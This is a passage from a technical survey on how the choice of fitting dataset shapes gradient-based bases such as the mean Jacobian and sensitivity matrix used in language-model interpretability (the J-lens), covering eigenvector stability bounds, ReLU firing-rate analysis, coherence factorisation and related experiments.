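| 100% | 45° | 45° |

If the angle were proportional to the share, a 10% share would turn the direction by 4.5 degrees and a 50% share by 22.5 degrees. The sensitivity matrix turns faster than the mean Jacobian because it squares the gradients, which raises the weight of a rare gradient from 3 to 9.

Adding a few rare inputs barely improves how well a basis with only one direction captures their gradients. With no rare inputs, the leading direction of $S$ is the first axis, which captures 50% of the squared length of a rare gradient. When rare inputs make up 1% of the dataset, the leading direction captures about 55%.

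The output may also be sensitive to some directions only on rare inputs. Suppose that one input in a thousand has a gradient of 10 along such a direction, while the others have a gradient of 1 along a common direction. The rare direction's mean square is $0.001\times10^2=0.1$, compared with about 1 for the common one. An analyst who keeps enough directions to cover 90% of the total would drop the rare direction, since the common one alone covers 91%. For the two to rank equally in the sensitivity matrix at that frequency, the rare gradient would have to be about 32. In the mean Jacobian, which averages effects without squaring them, it would have to be about 1,000, assuming the two directions affect different outputs.

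The J-lens averages over pairs of token positions, so the choice of weights also arises within a single set of prompts. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, built lenses for the openly available language model Qwen3-8B from 200 passages of Wikipedia text, then rebuilt the lenses using only the position pairs with the largest Jacobians. They tested each lens on six tasks by counting the combinations of layer and position at which an expected intermediate concept appeared among the lens's top ten words. The average count was 18.7 with all pairs, 22.1 with the fifth of pairs that had the largest Jacobians, and 16.5 with the top hundredth. The passages and the model were the same each time, so the differences came only from the weighting of the pairs.

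Engineers who use active subspaces face the same choice of weights. Grey and Constantine (2017) offer no general recipe for it in *Active Subspaces of Airfoil Shape Parameterizations*. They consider one input density better than another only if it better represents how the inputs vary in the given problem.

### What the support settles and what frequency settles

Changing how often each input appears in the fitting dataset doesn't change which directions the sensitivity matrix $S$ assigns zero, as long as every input keeps a nonzero weight. For any direction $v$, $v^{\top}Sv$ is an average of the squared responses $\|J(x)v\|^2$. These are never negative, so the average is zero only if a small step along $v$ has no first-order effect at any input in the dataset. For a continuous distribution, the effect must be zero at almost every input, meaning that any exceptions have total probability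 zero.

Changing how often inputs appear changes the size of their terms, but it can't make a positive term zero unless it removes the input. Two distributions that give positive weight to the same inputs therefore agree on which directions are exactly irrelevant, though they may rank the others differently. A direction is exactly irrelevant under a mixture only if it is exactly irrelevant under both parts, so adding data can remove directions from the irrelevant set but never add to it. In the rotation example, the smaller eigenvalue of $S$ is zero without rare inputs and 0.043 when they make up 1% of the data.

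How much the dataset matters depends on the function. If $f$ depends on its inputs only through one combination $a^{\top}x$, every gradient is a multiple of $a$, and the dataset affects only the eigenvalue. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (Constantine, Dow and Wang, 2013) notes that a single gradient then reveals the direction, provided it isn't zero. If instead $f(x)=\|x\|^2$, the gradient is $2x$ and the averaged matrix is $4\,\mathbb E[xx^{\top}]$. When the data are centred on zero, the eigenvectors of this matrix are the principal components of the data, so the dataset determines the entire ranking.

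Statisticians use the difference between span and ranking. In *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023) study outputs that depend on only a few combinations of many inputs. They smooth the gradients and reweight the sample to average over a Gaussian distribution instead of the data's own. This changes the matrix, but its nonzero directions still span the same space. The method requires a known density that is positive everywhere, so it doesn't suit text, and reweighting can't give influence to an input missing from the sample.

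A zero also implies less for a finite dataset than for a continuous range of inputs. Constantine and colleagues prove that if $f$ has zero gradient along some directions everywhere in its domain, two inputs that differ only along those directions give the same output. This requires being able to move from one input to the other without leaving the domain, but a fitting dataset is a collection of separate points. If $h=-1$ for every input in the dataset, the slope of $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ is zero at every input, so $S$ is zero, but moving $h$ to 1 would still change the output.

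In practice, analysts also drop directions with small but positive eigenvalues. Zahm, Constantine and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions*, bound the cost of doing this when the inputs are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$. If $R$ is the projection onto the dropped directions, the best approximation that ignores them has a mean squared error of at most

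$$\operatorname{trace}\!\big(\Sigma\,R^{\top}S\,R\big).$$

When all inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, this is the sum of the dropped eigenvalues. Because of $\Sigma$, the spread of the inputs matters as well as the gradients, which is also why LIB whitens its activations. The guarantee covers only the average error, so a mean squared error of 0.1 could come from a squared error of 100 on one input in a thousand and zero on the rest.

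A worst-case measure removes frequencies altogether. Hokanson and Constantine (2019), in *A Lipschitz Matrix for Parameter Reduction in Computational Science*, look for the smallest matrix $L$ such that

$$|f(x_1)-f(x_2)|\le\|L(x_1-x_2)\|$$

for every pair of inputs in a chosen domain. The matrix $L^{\top}L$ is then an upper bound on the squared sensitivity along every direction at every input, and so on the sensitivity matrix for every distribution over that domain. In the ranking example it would give the rare direction a weight of 100 and the everyday direction a weight of 1, however rare the large gradient was. The choice of domain still matters, and so does the sample. Hokanson and Constantine can compute the matrix exactly for only a few functions, and otherwise they estimate it from sampled values and gradients. Such an estimate can miss a large gradient that occurs only outside the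 sample.

### Why the mean Jacobian can lose a direction that every input uses

The argument about zeros fails for the mean Jacobian because the terms in $\bar Jv=\frac1n\sum_xJ(x)v$ can have opposite signs. In the earlier absolute-value example, the slopes cancelled because half the inputs were positive. If a fraction $p$ of the inputs is positive, the mean slope is $2p-1$, so a dataset with 90% positive inputs gives 0.8 instead of zero. Both datasets contain inputs of both signs, so whether $h$ appears in the basis depends only on their proportions. Adding data can therefore remove a direction from the mean Jacobian, but not from the sensitivity matrix.

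Cancellation need not be exact to push a direction below an analyst's cut-off. Averaging cannot make an irrelevant direction $v$ look important, though, because if $J(x)v$ is zero for every input $x$, its mean is also zero.

The same problem arises in statistics. If an output is $f(u^{\top}x)$ for an unknown direction $u$, the mean gradient is $u$ multiplied by the mean of $f'$. Yuan and colleagues note that the mean gradient identifies $u$ only if the mean of $f'$ isn't zero. A standard example where this fails is squaring, because its slope averages to zero when $u^{\top}x$ is centred on zero. *On Stein's Identity and Near-Optimal Estimation in High-dimensional Index Models* (Yang, Balasubramanian and Liu, 2017) excludes such functions from its first-order method by assumption. If the output depends on several directions, the mean gradient can't identify them all because it is a single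 vector, but the average of the gradients' outer products can.

### A ReLU network in which data enters only through firing rates

A network with one hidden layer shows exactly which features of a dataset matter. Let the later activation be

$$y=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1h+b).$$

Row $k$ of $W_1$, written $a_k^{\top}$, holds the input weights of hidden unit $k$, and column $k$ of $W_2$, written $c_k$, holds its output weights. The unit *fires* when its input is positive. Its slope is then 1, and otherwise it is 0. Let $m_k(x)$ be 1 if unit $k$ fires on input $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. The Jacobian is

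$$J(x)=\sum_k m_k(x)\,c_k\,a_k^{\top}.$$

Only $m_k(x)$ varies with the input. Averaging replaces it with $p_k$, the fraction of inputs on which unit $k$ fires:

$$\bar J=\sum_k p_k\,c_k\,a_k^{\top}.$$

In the sensitivity matrix, the Jacobian appears twice, which produces products $m_k(x)m_l(x)$. These equal 1 only when both units fire. If $p_{kl}$ is the fraction of inputs on which units $k$ and $l$ fire together, then

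$$S=\sum_{k,l}p_{kl}\,(c_k^{\top}c_l)\,a_k\,a_l^{\top}.$$

The weights thus fix the matrices being averaged, and the dataset determines how much each contributes to the average. In a ReLU layer with 3,072 hidden units, the number in GPT-2 small, the dataset can affect the mean Jacobian only through the units' 3,072 firing rates, and the sensitivity matrix only through those rates and the rates at which about 4.7 million pairs of units fire together. Two different collections of text would give the same mean Jacobian if each unit fired as often on one as on the other. A unit that never fires on the fitting dataset contributes nothing to either matrix, however large its weights are.

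The two averages can respond differently to the same change of data. Let $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$, and compare two datasets of two inputs each:

- **Firing together:** The inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both units fire on the first input and neither fires on the second. The leading direction of $S$ is (0.71, 0.71), and the direction (0.71, −0.71) gets exactly zero.
- **Firing separately:** The inputs are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). One unit fires on each input. The sensitivity matrix is half the identity matrix, so all directions rank equally.

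In both datasets, each unit fires on half the inputs, so the mean gradient is (½, ½). An analyst who compared only the mean Jacobians would find no difference.

If every unit fires on every input, the network is linear over that dataset, and the Jacobian is the constant matrix $W_2W_1$. The formulas also extend to smooth nonlinearities, with average slopes in place of firing rates and average products of slopes in place of joint rates. In deeper ReLU networks, the formulas depend on how often all the units along a path through the network fire together. Attention adds more complicated terms, because the strength of the connection between two positions depends on the input.

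### How far can the directions turn?

A standard result, the Davis–Kahan theorem, limits how much the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can turn when the matrix changes. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a convenient version. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the sensitivity matrices for two datasets, and let $\theta$ be the angle between their $j$-th eigenvectors. Then

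$$\sin\theta\le\frac{2\,\|S'-S\|}{\min(\lambda_{j-1}-\lambda_j,\;\lambda_j-\lambda_{j+1})},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the $j$-th eigenvalue of $S$. For the leading eigenvector, only the gap below it counts. The norm in the numerator is the largest factor by which the difference between the matrices stretches any vector. A direction is therefore stable if the change in the matrix is small compared with the distance to the neighbouring eigenvalues.

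For a mixture, the change is $\varepsilon(S_Q-S_P)$, so the bound on the sine of the angle grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the share of new data. In the rotation example, the norm of $S_Q-S_P$ is 8.53 and the gap is 1. With a 1% share of rare inputs, the bound is $\sin\theta\le0.17$, which limits the angle to 9.8 degrees. The actual angle is 2.6 degrees. Above a share of about 6%, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer restricts the angle.

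The bound is loose in that case, but Yu and colleagues show that no smaller constant would work in general. In a simplified form of their example, a matrix has eigenvalue 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second. After a change in the data, these eigenvalues are 1.99 and 2. The leading direction turns by 90 degrees, although the matrix changes by only 1.01, just over half of the original gap of 2.

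When eigenvalues are equal, there is no gap between them to limit how far a small change in the data can rotate the eigenvectors. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) gives the example of $\|x\|^2$ with uniformly distributed inputs, where all the eigenvalues are equal. If one input then varies slightly more than the rest, it becomes the leading direction, but a slight increase in another input's spread can make that input the leading direction instead.

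A group of directions can span a stable subspace even when the individual directions are unstable. If the eigenvalues are 2.01, 2 and 0.1, a small change in the data can rotate the first two eigenvectors by a large angle within the plane they span, but it will hardly move the plane itself. When an analyst keeps the top $k$ directions, the stability of the subspace they span depends on the gap at the cut-off. For the live and quiet subspaces of Noroozi and colleagues, this is the gap between the 1,536th and 1,537th singular values. Unless the singular values drop sharply there, the bound does little to limit how far the subspaces can move. Directions that swap across such a cut-off have nearly equal average effects, so the swap makes little difference on the fitting dataset but may make more on other inputs.

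Wedin's theorem gives the corresponding limit for singular vectors, which the mean Jacobian requires. In the form used by Ostrow and colleagues, let $E$ be the change in the matrix and let $\Delta_k=\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}$ be the gap after the $k$-th singular value. If $\|E\|$ is smaller than $\Delta_k$, the largest angle $\theta_k$ between the old and new top-$k$ subspaces satisfies

$$\sin\theta_k\le\frac{\|E\|}{\Delta_k-\|E\|}.$$

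In the one-hidden-layer ReLU network, $\|E\|$ is at most $\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|$ times the largest change in any unit's firing rate. An analyst could therefore bound how far the directions move by counting how often each unit fires on the new dataset, without computing new Jacobians.

Averaging Jacobians can remove the gaps between singular values. Ostrow and colleagues construct a set of Jacobians that all have the same steeply falling singular values, assigned to a fixed set of directions in a random order for each input. Each Jacobian has a clear leading direction, but the singular values of the mean all approach the same number as the number of inputs grows. In a finite dataset, the order of the mean's directions is therefore determined by sampling noise, and another sample from the same source would give a different order. The construction is artificial, but the Jacobians of real language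 models also differ considerably from their mean.

The same bounds cover sampling error, because a finite dataset gives a slightly different matrix from the distribution it was drawn from. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* recommends placing the cut-off at the largest gap for this reason. *A Probabilistic Subspace Bound with Application to Active Subspaces* (2018) proves that the sampled subspace is probably accurate if there is a gap, a few eigenvalues dominate and the sample is large enough. The required sample size depends partly on the largest gradient in the domain, which is usually unknown. Constantine and colleagues warn that if a function varies only in a small part of its domain, the sampled gradients may not reveal the directions in which it varies.

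### The mean Jacobian as a regression slope

Yan and colleagues connect the mean Jacobian to linear regression, which gives another account of how the dataset affects it. Let $p(h)$ be the probability density of the activations, and let $f(h)$ be the later activation. The *score* is the gradient of the log density, $s(h)=\nabla\log p(h)$, which points towards more probable activations. With a single entry, integration by parts gives

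$$\mathbb E[f'(h)]=\int f'(h)\,p(h)\,dh=-\int f(h)\,p'(h)\,dh=-\mathbb E[f(h)\,s(h)],$$

provided that $f(h)p(h)$ vanishes at both ends. With many entries, the same steps give the score identity:

$$\bar J=-\mathbb E\big[f(h)\,s(h)^{\top}\big].$$

The average slope therefore depends on the values of $f$ and on how the density rises and falls. If the activations are Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the score is $-\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$, and the identity becomes

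$$\bar J=\operatorname{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\Sigma^{-1}.$$

This is a form of Stein's lemma. The right-hand side is the least-squares slope for predicting the later activation from the earlier one. For Gaussian activations, the mean Jacobian is therefore the slope of the best linear predictor, and for a given $f$ it depends on the dataset only through $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. For $f(h)=h^2$, the mean Jacobian and the regression slope both equal $2\mu$. Both are zero when $\mu=0$, which is the cancellation problem again. The data is then symmetric around the parabola's lowest point, so the best-fitting straight line is flat.

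The two slopes can differ when the activations aren't Gaussian. Let $f(h)=h^3$, where $h$ is distributed symmetrically around zero with variance $\sigma^2$. The mean slope is $3\sigma^2$, and the regression slope is $\mathbb E[h^4]/\sigma^2$. The ratio of the regression slope to the mean slope is one-third of the kurtosis, $\mathbb E[h^4]/\sigma^4$, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, so the slopes agree. The Laplace distribution has heavier tails and a kurtosis of 6, so its regression slope is twice its mean slope.

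Yan and colleagues derive the difference in general. If $r(h)=s(h)+\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$ is the part of the score that a Gaussian wouldn't have, then

$$W^{*}-\bar J=\mathbb E\big[(f(h)-\mathbb E f(h))\,r(h)^{\top}\big],$$

where $W^{*}$ is the regression slope. The difference vanishes if the activations are Gaussian or if $f$ is linear. A separate error remains even with the best slope, since no linear map can reproduce a curved function.

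They estimated both errors at each layer of Qwen3-8B and found that the errors are smaller in layers closer to the output. They suggest that this explains why the J-lens works poorly in early layers. They calculate the total error by adding the squared size of the slope difference to the squared error from curvature. This sum is exact only for whitened activations, because in general the slope difference must first be weighted by the covariance of the activations.

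Ostrow and colleagues object to the regression account because transformer activations are far from Gaussian. Some entries have heavy tails, and a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The score identity doesn't require Gaussian activations, and the bias formula accounts for departures from Gaussianity, so the objection is about how large the bias is in practice. If the bias is large, the mean Jacobian still gives average effects on the fitting dataset, but it may be a poor linear predictor.

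The regression account also treats the later activation as a function of $h$ alone, but in a transformer it depends on other token positions too, and their contents are usually correlated with $h$. Suppose an earlier word determines both $h$ and the final output, but the network never uses $h$ to compute that output. Regression would show a strong relationship between $h$ and the output, while the Jacobian with respect to $h$ would be zero. The two can therefore differ even when the activations are Gaussian.

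## How much do Jacobians vary between inputs, and what does their average keep?

The choice of fitting dataset can affect the mean Jacobian and the sensitivity matrix only if the network's Jacobian varies between inputs. The size of the effect depends on how much the Jacobians of trained models vary.

### 768 Jacobians from each of four language models

Ostrow and colleagues compared Jacobians across inputs in four openly available models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. They took six prompts from each of 16 datasets. Six of the datasets were Wikipedia in English, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Swahili, and the other ten contained Python, JavaScript, database queries, mathematical web pages, school word problems, dialogues, news, poems, contract clauses and recipes. They cut each of the 96 prompts to 57 tokens and computed the exact Jacobian at eight positions,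 which gave 768 matrices per model. Each matrix describes how a change at the middle block affects the last block one token later.

They then averaged the 768 matrices and compared the result with the individual ones. They took the logarithms of each matrix's 100 largest singular values and used them to plot each Jacobian as a point on a two-dimensional map. To compare the singular vectors, they measured the distance between the subspaces spanned by each matrix's top 100. This distance is 0 for identical subspaces and about 14.1 for subspaces at right angles. They present the plots as showing that averaging can produce singular values and vectors far from those of the individual Jacobians.

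The plots don't include overlap scores, so they don't show whether the mean shares 80 of its 100 leading directions with a typical Jacobian or only 10. The map of singular values also doesn't distinguish the datasets, so much of the scatter could be between Swahili and Python, or between two positions in the same recipe. Only differences between datasets would make the choice of dataset important.

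The Jacobians probably seem more variable when measured one token ahead than they would at the same position. Each transformer block adds its output to its input, so a change in an activation also passes unchanged to the last block at that position, and this contribution is the same for every prompt. A change can reach the next position only through attention, whose strength depends on the prompt.

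### How steep spectra can average to a flat one

Averaging can hide structure that every individual Jacobian has. The earlier construction by Ostrow and colleagues, in which shuffled singular values average out, has the form

$$X_i=U\,P_i\,\Sigma\,P_i^{\top}V^{\top}.$$

Here $U$ and $V$ hold the shared directions, $\Sigma$ holds steeply falling singular values, and $P_i$ shuffles their order at random for input $i$.

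Suppose three directions have strengths 1, 0.1 and 0.01 at every input, each ten times the next, but their order changes between inputs. If each direction has each strength equally often, its average strength over many inputs approaches $(1+0.1+0.01)/3=0.37$. With 768 inputs, the three averages would typically be within about 0.02 of that value.

The sensitivity matrix helps when effects of opposite sign cancel, but it wouldn't help here, because the mean squared strength is also the same for all three directions, at about 0.34. The directions are equally important on average over this dataset, and a ranked list can't show that a different one dominates at each input.

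### Magnitude, lag coherence and context coherence

To explain which directions survive averaging, Ostrow and colleagues split the mean Jacobian's response to a direction into three factors. Call a prompt together with a position in it a context, $c$, and let $K(c,\tau)$ be the Jacobian from that position to the final layer $\tau$ tokens later. Averaging over the lags $\tau$ gives one matrix per context, $G_c$, and averaging those over contexts gives the mean Jacobian $\bar J$. For a unit vector $v$, define

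$$a(v)=\mathbb E_{c,\tau}\|K(c,\tau)v\|,\qquad \rho_\tau(v)=\frac{\mathbb E_c\|G_c v\|}{a(v)},\qquad \rho_c(v)=\frac{\|\bar Jv\|}{\mathbb E_c\|G_c v\|}.$$

The *magnitude* $a$ is the average size of the response, whatever its direction. The *lag coherence* $\rho_\tau$ measures how well the responses at different later tokens agree, and the *context coherence* $\rho_c$ how well the responses in different contexts agree. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. The denominators cancel when the factors are multiplied, so

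$$\|\bar Jv\|=a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v),$$

and the leading singular direction of the mean Jacobian is the one with the largest product.

Suppose a step along $v$ changes a single later number by these amounts:

| Context | One token later | Two tokens later | Average over lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 3 | −5 | −1 |

The magnitude is $(3+1+3+5)/4=3$. The averages over lags have a mean size of 1.5, so the lag coherence is $1.5/3=0.5$. Their signed mean is 0.5, so the context coherence is $0.5/1.5$, or one-third. Multiplying the magnitude by both coherences gives 0.5, a sixth of the magnitude. Averaging over contexts first can change the individual coherences, but not the product.

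If a direction's effect reverses in half of all contexts, as in the absolute-value example, its context coherence is 0, however large its magnitude. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt that begins with the statement that today is opposite day. A model that follows this rule has to process later words differently, so the same change in an activation may have the opposite effect on its answer.

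Averaging can also weaken an effect that never reverses. If a direction produces equally strong responses in $n$ equally common contexts, each at right angles to the others, the mean response has $1/\sqrt n$ of the individual strength, or a quarter for 16 contexts. More generally, the squared length of the mean response equals the average inner product between the responses in two independently chosen contexts. Ostrow and colleagues use this to show that if each Jacobian is a shared part plus a context-specific part, and the context-specific responses rarely align, the mean Jacobian stays close to the shared part. By Wedin's bound, its leading directions also stay close to those of the shared part, provided the shared singular values are far enough apart.

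### Tests on a toy language

Measuring coherence is easier when the right answer is known, so Ostrow and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences. They generated the tokens with a hidden Markov model, a random process whose state is only partly visible. In the first two experiments, the model had three independent hidden states, each at one of eight places on a ring. At each step, a state usually moved around the ring at its own speed, with some random drift, and otherwise jumped to a random place. One token in five revealed all three states and the rest revealed nothing, so a good predictor had to retain information from the last revealing token. The best possible predictor for this process, a Bayes filter, has a formula from which the three factors can be calculated.

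The first experiment varied only how long the states persisted, giving predicted magnitudes of 0.82, 1.23 and 1.50. The second varied only their speeds, giving predicted lag coherences of 1 for a stationary state, 0.35 for one that moved a quarter-turn per token, and 0.24 for one that moved a half-turn. For each experiment, Ostrow and colleagues trained eight two-layer transformers and computed the mean Jacobian from both the token embeddings and the activations between the two layers. In the first experiment, the leading directions always matched the hidden states in the predicted order. In the second, the order differed in only one transformer, and only in the activations between the layers.

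The third experiment varied context coherence. Each state now had two possible values, and a key in the previous token determined whether the current token showed the true value or the opposite one. The key inverted one state half the time, another 12.5% of the time and the last never, so the predicted context coherences were 0, 0.75 and 1. The Bayes filter matched these values. The transformers' directions followed the predicted order more noisily, and several leading directions corresponded to other things, such as the key itself or whether the token revealed anything.

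The coherences themselves matched the predictions less well. The state that should have had a context coherence of 0 scored much higher in the transformers, and the other two scored lower than predicted. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may be biased toward computations that work the same way in every context. This explanation is plausible between the two layers, because the first layer could combine the key with the displayed value and pass on a corrected value, whose effect no longer reverses, but it can't explain the result for the token embeddings, which contain nothing from the previous token. Part of the discrepancy may come from the measurement. The researchers located each state's direction by regressing activations on the true state, and a token that shows the wrong value half the time contains no information about the true one.

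In a final test, they predicted how persistent a stationary state had to be to rank above a moving one. The prediction was exact for the Bayes filter. Across 220 transformers, it was off by up to about 0.07 (persistence ranges from 0 to 1), with errors in opposite directions at the two depths. The theory predicts rankings in small transformers fairly well and exact values less well. Nobody has yet reported the context coherence, under this definition, of directions in a large language model.

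### A few position pairs supply most of the average

The mean Jacobian weights every pair of positions equally, but pairs with larger Jacobians contribute more to it. Yan and colleagues defined a pair's energy as the squared size of its Jacobian and measured it throughout Qwen3-8B. A small fraction of pairs held most of the energy, and this concentration increased in later layers. High-energy pairs fell into two groups. In one, the earlier and later activations were at the same or nearby positions, where the model is preparing its next token. The other involved a few special positions that influenced many later tokens or were influenced by many earlier ones.

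Yan and colleagues rebuilt the lens without low-energy pairs because they reasoned that these pairs mostly add noise. The table extends the earlier counts of expected concepts to more versions of the lens and to two of the six tasks.

| Pairs in the average | Mean of six tasks | Multi-step reasoning | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 16.6 | 40.1 |
| Top 50% by energy | 18.6 | 15.6 | 38.5 |
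| Top 20% | 22.1 | 16.4 | 48.4 |
| Top 10% | 22.0 | 15.8 | 47.4 |
| Top 1% | 16.5 | 13.3 | 31.6 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 13.3 | 33.6 |
| Different positions only | 15.0 | 16.8 | 30.4 |

Keeping the top 10% to 20% of pairs raised the average score by nearly a fifth, so most of the pairs in the ordinary lens were unnecessary or harmful on this measure. The top 1% did worse than the full set, perhaps because an average over so few pairs keeps more of each pair's peculiarities. None of the energy filters improved multi-step reasoning. It scored best without same-position pairs, which suggests that the intermediate concepts in those tasks act mainly on later tokens.

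These results come from one model and 200 fitting examples. The count also rises when a lens shows the expected word in more places, but doesn't fall when the lens shows it where it doesn't belong. Even so, the results are relevant to what a mean Jacobian represents. A pair with a large Jacobian can dominate the average even if most other pairs behave differently, so what the average keeps isn't necessarily typical.

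### The alternative of not averaging

An analyst can avoid the compromise by describing each input separately. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) showed how to write a language model's computation on one input as one matrix per token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results reproduces the output. The method works because each nonlinear step in many current models multiplies its input by something that depends on the input. Golden fixes these multipliers, such as attention weights and normalisation factors, at their values for the given prompt and then differentiates. Golden later reported relative errors below $10^{-13}$ for models with up to 14 billion parameters in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*.

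Golden's matrices reproduce the output, but they aren't ordinary Jacobians. Take the activation function $x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ at $x=2$, where the sigmoid equals 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Golden's method treats the sigmoid as a fixed multiplier of 0.88, and $0.88\times2$ gives the output. The true derivative is 1.09, because changing $x$ also changes the sigmoid. This derivative predicts the effect of a small change in $x$, but multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18 rather than the output. A basis built from Golden's matrices would therefore describe how the model produced one output but could misrepresent how sensitive that output is to small changes in the input.

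In these matrices, a single direction often accounts for nearly all of the effect. Golden measured the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, over 100 short phrases. A value of 1 means only one direction has any effect. The matrix for the first token averaged 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. But the directions are specific to one prompt, because the first token's matrix changes when the rest of the sequence changes. Golden notes that the matrices would be extremely different even a short distance away in embedding space.

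In a pilot experiment, such a matrix carried content from one prompt into another. Golden computed the matrix at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into that prompt's activations. When asked to continue a sentence about a painting, Qwen 3 8B then wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge. Averaging is meant to remove this kind of prompt-specific content.

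The full calculation took about 10 seconds for eight tokens on Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds on Qwen 3 14B. A shortcut that finds only the leading singular vectors handled 100 tokens with 16 vectors each, or just over 400 tokens with one vector each. At 10 seconds each, 1,000 short prompts would take under three hours. The bigger difficulty would be working out which directions correspond across the 1,000 separate sets.

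### Do the leading directions line up across inputs?

The Jacobians of trained transformer blocks share some directions. In *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) computed the Jacobians of single blocks in more than 30 language models, excluding the skip connection. They checked whether the top singular vectors of one Jacobian also diagonalised another, and called a close match coupling. Coupling between different tokens was strong for Jacobians that described a token's effect on itself, and present but varied from pair to pair for those that described one token's effect on another. Untrained models showed neither kind of coupling, and in two models with available training checkpoints, coupling between layers grew throughout training.

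Aubry and colleagues found evidence of shared structure, but they compared tokens and layers within a prompt, and tokens in one prompt share a context. Their result doesn't establish that the structure is shared across the prompts in a fitting dataset. A gradient-defined basis needs directions that align across different texts, such as a recipe and a contract. It also usually depends on a chain of many blocks, and modest differences at each block could accumulate.

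Studies of image generators, which turn a list of random numbers (the latent code) into a picture, have compared Jacobians at different inputs and reached conflicting conclusions. In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, Wang and Ponce (2021) computed $J^{\top}J$ at hundreds of random codes, using a measure of perceived image difference as the output. They took the eigenvectors at one code, measured how strongly each changed the image at another code, and correlated the logarithms of these effects with the logarithms of the second code's own eigenvalues. The average correlation was 0.934 in the generator BigGAN. In the StyleGAN family it was 0.64 to 0.73 for the original random codes and 0.87 to 0.89 for an intermediate layer called W. Wang and Ponce concluded that a single averaged matrix was a sensible description of each generator, and found that its eigenvectors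 made it easier to search for the code that produces a given image.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*, came to the opposite view of the W layer in StyleGAN2. They computed singular vectors separately at each code, measured the distances between the subspaces these spanned, and concluded that the layer is "globally warped", so no fixed set of directions suits all of it. Long steps along fixed directions also damaged the images much more than long steps along local ones.

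Choi and colleagues used the Jacobian of the network before the W layer, which shows where activations spread, as a local form of PCA would. Wang and Ponce used the Jacobian of what comes after the code, which shows what the output is sensitive to and is therefore closer to a gradient-defined basis. However, their correlation can stay high even when the leading eigenvectors differ between inputs. Suppose the eigenvalues at one input are 100, 50, 0.1 and 0.001, and the top two eigenvectors at another input are rotated by 45 degrees within the plane they span. The effects along the rotated pair are each 75, but the logarithms of the effects and eigenvalues still have a correlation above 0.99. The result is good evidence that strong and weak directions remain so across inputs. It is much weaker evidence that the first direction stays first, which also matters to anyone who interprets directions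 one at a time.

### General structure, or lost context?

Yan and colleagues describe the J-lens as showing what an activation tends to lead to across contexts. On that view, averaging is useful because it cancels effects specific to single prompts. Gurnee and colleagues' concept swaps support this, since they changed answers to prompts that were not used to fit the lens. Murphy and Brostow also found that J-lens directions arrange words similarly in different models. They compared 23 language models from five families on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement and unrelated arrangements score about 0. Agreement between families rose from 0.50 at the first block to 0.78 in late layers.

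Some of that agreement was already present in the models' unembedding vectors, which need no fitting dataset and agreed at 0.64. The mean Jacobian raised agreement above that level in late layers and lowered it below that level at the first block. Murphy and Brostow also fitted nearly all the lenses on the same number of passages from the same Wikipedia collection, which could have made the lenses more alike.

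On the other reading, averaging discards part of the computation. By the factorisation, this happens whenever context coherence is below 1, and the quiet directions that Noroozi and colleagues removed from Gemma-2-2B did contribute to its predictions. It is unknown how much of that contribution had cancelled in the mean, but anyone who computes full Jacobians could check by accumulating the sensitivity matrix $S$ alongside the mean $\bar J$. For a direction $v$, the ratio $\|\bar Jv\|^2/v^{\top}Sv$ is the share of its mean squared effect that is consistent across the dataset. If $v^{\top}Sv$ is large and the ratio is near zero, the direction has strong effects that cancel in the mean. Ostrow and colleagues also suggest searching for directions with low context coherence, and propose a variant of the lens that picks out effects that oscillate from token to token.

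The J-lens was designed to show what a model is disposed to say, and for that purpose the evidence favours the first reading. It doesn't support treating the mean Jacobian as a list of everything the model uses. Even the general part is general only across the fitting dataset, because context coherence is an average over that dataset. A direction that raises an output by 1 on prose and lowers it by 1 on code has a context coherence of 1 in a lens fitted on Wikipedia, and of 0 in a lens fitted on equal parts prose and code.

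## Do different datasets produce different directions in practice?

If two fitting datasets are samples from the same source, such as two sets of 100 English web pages, their mean Jacobians differ only by sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the sample size $n$ grows. If the datasets come from different sources, such as English and Chinese pages, their mean Jacobians may converge to different limits, in which case more data won't make the two lenses match. Experiments so far suggest that a fairly small sample is enough for many purposes, but that changing the language of the text can greatly change what a lens shows.

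### More data from one source

In an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested how much data the J-lens needs. They fitted lenses for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1 to 1,000 prompts and scored each lens in two ways. For the reading score, they used prompts in which the model has to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and checked how high the concept ranked in the lens. For the causal score, they removed the activation's component along the concept's direction and measured how much the model's predictions changed. With as few as 10 prompts, the J-lens beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens, which uses regression to predict the final layer. More prompts brought modest improvements.

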